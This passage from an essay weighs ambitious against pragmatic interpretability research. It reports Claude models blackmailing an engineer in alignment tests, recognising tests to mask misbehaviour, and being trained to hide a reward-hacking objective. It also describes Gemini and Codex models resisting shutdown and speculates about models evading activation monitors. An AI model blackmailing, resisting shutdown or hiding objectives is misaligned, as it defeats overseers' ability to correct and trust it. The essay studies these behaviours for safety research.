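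The bet is also hard to refute. Whenever an estimate fails, the bet's defenders can say that an explanation exists but nobody has found it yet, much as the quinarians left gaps for undiscovered animals. Competing with sampling makes the programme easier to test, because the estimator has to succeed within a fixed amount of computation. Christiano thinks that if the centre is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

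His other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and he gives it less than even odds. A strong argument against it comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. The centre proposes to watch training instead and record each piece of structure as it forms. This might work for a developer with full access to the training run, but not for an outsider who receives only the weights. The centre also doesn't yet know how to write the structure down. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

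A conjecture stronger than the matching sampling principle has failed. When someone estimates an average from N samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The centre had hoped that some mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, and so strictly beat sampling. That would have given it a formal target to replace the undefined word "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, after the centre had worked on the problem for about a person-year. They consider it only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute because the principle requires an estimator only to match sampling.

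The most immediate objection is scale, since a language model has billions of weights rather than 432. The centre replies that it can start with random networks and learn to update its estimates at each step of training, treating the weights as partly structured and partly random. It hasn't yet shown this for a network whose weights are all trained. It also needs to handle real prompts, which don't follow a known bell curve. Its researchers are willing to learn about prompts from samples because, although training might optimise a model to fool them, nobody has optimised the world to do so. They have spent very little time on the details.

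Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him giving odds of 5% or 10% on a podcast in November and calling the approach "a bank shot". Christiano still considers the approach the most promising single backup if existing alignment methods fail.

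## Choosing between the approaches when time is short

While the Alignment Research Center works on its backup, companies keep releasing models, and the people who test them have to use methods that already work. Two experiments at Anthropic are good evidence of how much theory that testing needs.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

In one of Anthropic's alignment tests, researchers watch whether a model blackmails an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on these tests because it recognised them and chose the most ethical action to pass.

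Jack Lindsey's team found a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. They then subtracted it while the model took the tests:

v = activations on a prompt about a test − activations on a matching prompt

steered activations = activations − s × v

Here s sets the strength of the steering. With the direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

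According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, so the team had to keep exploring. The direction may also have included something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misconduct it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubts that this happened with Sonnet 4.5. One way to check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misconduct rises as much.

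The researchers needed only one general idea for this, that models tend to represent concepts as directions. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts, though many people had hoped they would supply cleaner directions.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional research paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

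Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour and examined sparse autoencoder features. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

Nanda's team admires the experiment but points out that the training data included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions were therefore elaborate searches for those documents, and a model that developed a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

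Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to do without the data. Their tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The other reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

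‖h − ĥ‖²

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the writer for drifting too far from ordinary language. The rebuilt activations eventually accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

They gave this tool to an AI agent and asked it to audit the model with the hidden objective. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Its success depended on which training data it could search:

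| Data the agent could search | What the written explanations added |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the objective, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| Only the early data, with the invented documents | Nothing, because a search found those documents almost at once |
| All of it | A higher success rate |

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, the model added chocolate, and the explanations described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help with any of the three datasets. However, the model that writes the explanations began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper. It might sometimes mention the paper because of that earlier learning rather than because of what the activation contains. This matters less to an auditor who only wants a lead than to someone who wants to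 know what the model was representing at that moment.

The tool requires even less theory than a sparse autoencoder, because it does not assume that activations are sums of sparse directions. But the lack of theory made it harder to choose which layer to read. When the researchers read activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the explanations listed individual biases but never mentioned reward models. They had to read just before the midpoint, and they knew to look there because an earlier study of the same model had found a relevant feature at that depth. A team auditing an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, unless it had a theory that predicted where models represent such things.

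### Reading a model's internals after something goes wrong

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations for five such conversations. The model was representing the language it would use well before it switched, apparently because it had inferred that the user might not be a native English speaker. In the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne".

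This led them to inspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with the responses left in the original language. They had drawn a hypothesis from the explanations and found evidence for it in the data, without needing a theory of how models choose a language.

The explanations can also be wrong. On a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text, but claims about what a model believes are much harder to check.

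The researchers faced this difficulty when they used the tool to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the tool's explanations referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of the 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in words. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

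The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. These are sensible checks, but they only show the measure moves in the right direction. On the blackmail test it detected less recognition than was explicit in the model's output, so a low reading doesn't show that a model believes a situation is real.

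The stakes are higher when a model attacks a real computer system or tries to cover up a forbidden action. Lindsey writes that his team has invested heavily in explaining such incidents, because the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Four views of what to work on

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and thought that most existing techniques worked poorly on long written reasoning and on models that act as agents. Models had also started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested.

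The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values work that could help within two to five years, because it thinks those scenarios are the most important to influence. It would prefer frequent tests even if advanced AI were 20 years away, since it believes research progresses faster with feedback.

Researchers get feedback from proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that somebody trained into a model. Success on a proxy task should be convincing evidence of progress toward the researchers' actual goal, but it can fail to be. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

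The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the same change, so the explanation did not apply to every model.

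Nanda's team agrees that undirected basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. But it thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it, and its members disagree about the right balance. Their own rule is to explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that tests what they have found. Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead used such tasks mainly as a final check. Researchers on one project it supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what "the Assistant" is before finding a direction that seemed to represent that character. Nanda's team attributes such successes partly to unusually good judgement and to early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

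It is also unclear how crowded ambitious work is. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it. That seems like few for a problem this hard, but the field is small, and they may be a large share of it.

Within days, Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Gao worked on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. He compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals a little, but the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer may suddenly see that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming.

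His other argument is about future models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. If researchers know why an alignment method works, they can better judge which changes would break it. The Royal Navy's switch from lemons to limes supports this argument, although a simple trial would also have exposed that mistake.

Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can think of, so there is plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his group has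 since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the group did so by training new models with few connections, and has yet to apply the technique to existing ones.

One commenter on Gao's essay thought people could never fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter asked how the work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if researchers settled for a good but uncertain answer. The limit on what a person can hold in mind doesn't apply to the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments, because no person has to read them.

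In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt proposed that researchers train AI assistants to explain neural networks. He thinks that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious route is indirect and possibly hopeless. The assistants would practise, on a huge amount of data, a task that nobody could do well without knowing something about a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention.

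In the example from Steinhardt's group, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder receives only that list when it answers questions about the model's behaviour. People can also read the list, which for Steinhardt is the point of sparse features, whether or not they undo superposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool uses text instead of the list, and it produces false details. Steinhardt's proposal carries the same risk, since an assistant may score well on average and still invent the detail that an auditor needs.

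On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but over the previous year it had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail. Lindsey's practical reasons for the change are that researchers need to investigate incidents, that they need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and that written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on for monitoring. OpenAI has reported the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise. Work towards the earlier aim had continued at Anthropic as recently as August, when Turner and colleagues tried to separate useful weights from interference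 in a one-layer model.

The standards that each group sets for its own work imply what would count against it:

| Position | When the work should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Within about ten years, preferably two to five | Success on proxy tasks does not carry over to later models, or ambitious research produces methods that do better on the same tasks |
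| Gao | No fixed date | Scores on strict tests stop improving, or understanding small models does not help with larger ones |
| Steinhardt | No fixed date | Assistants do not improve with more data and computation, or people who use them predict a model no better |
| Anthropic | Within 6 to 18 months | By the middle of 2028 the work has not helped anyone catch, explain or prevent misbehaviour |

Anthropic's position is the easiest to refute because it includes a date. Gao's is the hardest to refute, although his tests make progress measurable. He admits that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the payoff is large enough to justify trying.

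### How the deadline changes the choice

The argument for quick results is that a method in use today is more useful than a theory that arrives too late. The strength of this argument depends on how long today's methods will keep working and how soon a theory might be ready.

Suppose a method works on today's models, but each year there is a 20% chance that some change breaks it for good. The chance that the method still works after T years is 0.8ᵀ. Suppose also that a theory would apply to any model, but researchers have a 7% chance of completing it each year. The chance that the theory is ready after T years is 1 − 0.93ᵀ.

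| Years until the help is needed | Method still works | Theory is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 11% | 52% |
| 20 | 1% | 77% |

With these numbers, the theory becomes the better choice after a little more than five years. If the yearly risk of the method breaking is 5% instead of 20%, it becomes the better choice after about 11 years. Much of the disagreement between Gao and the DeepMind team depends on these two rates, which neither side has measured.

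A direction calculated for one model is tied to that model, but the procedure for finding it may last longer. Anthropic again used a pair of contrasting prompts to find test recognition in Opus 4.6, and steering with the resulting directions again changed how often the model showed signs of recognising a test. Findings from case studies can also hold for later models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku before it, represents "rabbit" at the end of a poem's first line. When they edited the explanation to say "mouse" and steered the model with the difference, the rhyme changed about half the time. Sparse autoencoders lasted less well as a tool for detecting harmful requests, because simple probes did better.

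These examples suggest that methods break at a low rate, but they all come from broadly similar models, and the rate may not stay constant. If developers train a model against a monitor that reads its activations, the model may learn to represent the same things in a form the monitor misses. A commenter on Gao's essay suggested that, in the worst case, an AI system might encrypt its thoughts. Many methods could then fail at once, on the models that people most need to check. The possibility of such a failure is a better argument for theory than the steady 20% risk in the table, because a team could not prepare for it by re-testing its methods on today's models.

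The column for theory is also too generous because a finished theory might not be useful for safety. Learning mechanics mainly predicts averages, and nobody has used belief-state geometry to detect deception in a real model. But theory can be developed in parts. Explanations of modular addition and of the circle of months followed the observations within one to three years. A small theory that predicted which layer to read, or when a steering direction would stop working, could help long before anyone completed a general one.

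Nobody knows how many years are available. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly commentary, wrote in November that AI researchers far more capable than people might or might not arrive within a year if current trends continue. If the deadline is equally likely to be two years away or ten, the method has a 37% chance of working when someone needs it, and the theory has a 33% chance of being ready. These numbers are invented, so the difference is too small to settle the choice. In close cases like this, the DeepMind team favours planning for the short deadline, arguing that today's models are better stand-ins for the dangerous ones if those arrive soon.

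People can also change the deadline. In an account of its measurements, Anthropic notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordinated limits on the pace of development. An agreement that extended the deadline from two years to ten would reverse the ranking in the table. Anyone who expects such an agreement has more reason to fund theory now, since work that takes ten years would have to start before anyone signs it.

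A deadline is a reason to prefer work that will produce useful results soon, whichever approach it uses. Description is not always the faster approach. Gao's goal of describing a network completely could take longer to reach than many theories. The rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones came from theory, and engineers could use them almost immediately.

### What AI researchers can speed up

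AI systems do a growing share of research, which could bring the deadline closer but also help people meet it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Agents have already carried out entire descriptive studies. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, read explanations of its activations, formed hypotheses and wrote the report. Goodfire used agents to experiment on individual neurons and describe them, which would take people far too long. Cammarata wants researchers to run such experiments "at agentic scale" on a network's own neurons and circuits, instead of building ever more sophisticated tools to extract features listed in advance.

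This work suits agents because experiments on networks take little effort and are easy to repeat. But agents can make the same mistakes as human collectors. In the audit, they did worse when they could search all the training data than when they could search only the early part. They seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training, so they looked mainly there and missed the invented documents, and more searching would not have corrected that assumption.

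Somebody also has to judge the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another Claude model to grade the audit reports. Two of the researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs. The team chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. Future models will probably have been trained on text about it, so researchers will need new hidden objectives to test them.

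AI has made even more striking progress in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A system that can do this should be able to help theorists extend their proofs about learning rates and modular addition to more realistic networks.

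An internal OpenAI model has already settled one theoretical question by finding a counterexample to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture. But people had already stated that question precisely, as they have the Riemann hypothesis. Much of the difficulty in interpretability is in working out what the questions are. Theorists still lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, and they don't know what hidden states to look for in ordinary text. Nobody can prove a theorem about deception until somebody decides what the theorem should say. AI may learn to make such decisions too, but success at proving stated theorems is only weak evidence that it will.

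So far agents have done more for description than for theory, because a useful experiment can start from a vague question. Theory could gain more later, if people or AI systems turn its vague questions into precise ones. The result of the earlier calculation depends on which approach AI helps more. If AI raised the yearly chance of completing the theory from 7% to 30% and changed nothing else, the theory would overtake the method after about two and a half years instead of five. If agents also repaired existing methods quickly enough to cut the yearly risk of breakage from 20% to 5%, the theory would need about four and a half years to overtake the method.

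Theory has one advantage when the researcher is an AI system that people don't fully trust. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so people only have to check that the theorem states what they need. No comparable tool exists for checking an AI system's report that it examined a model's neurons and found nothing dangerous. People would have to repeat some of the experiments, or plant problems in other models and see whether the system finds them.
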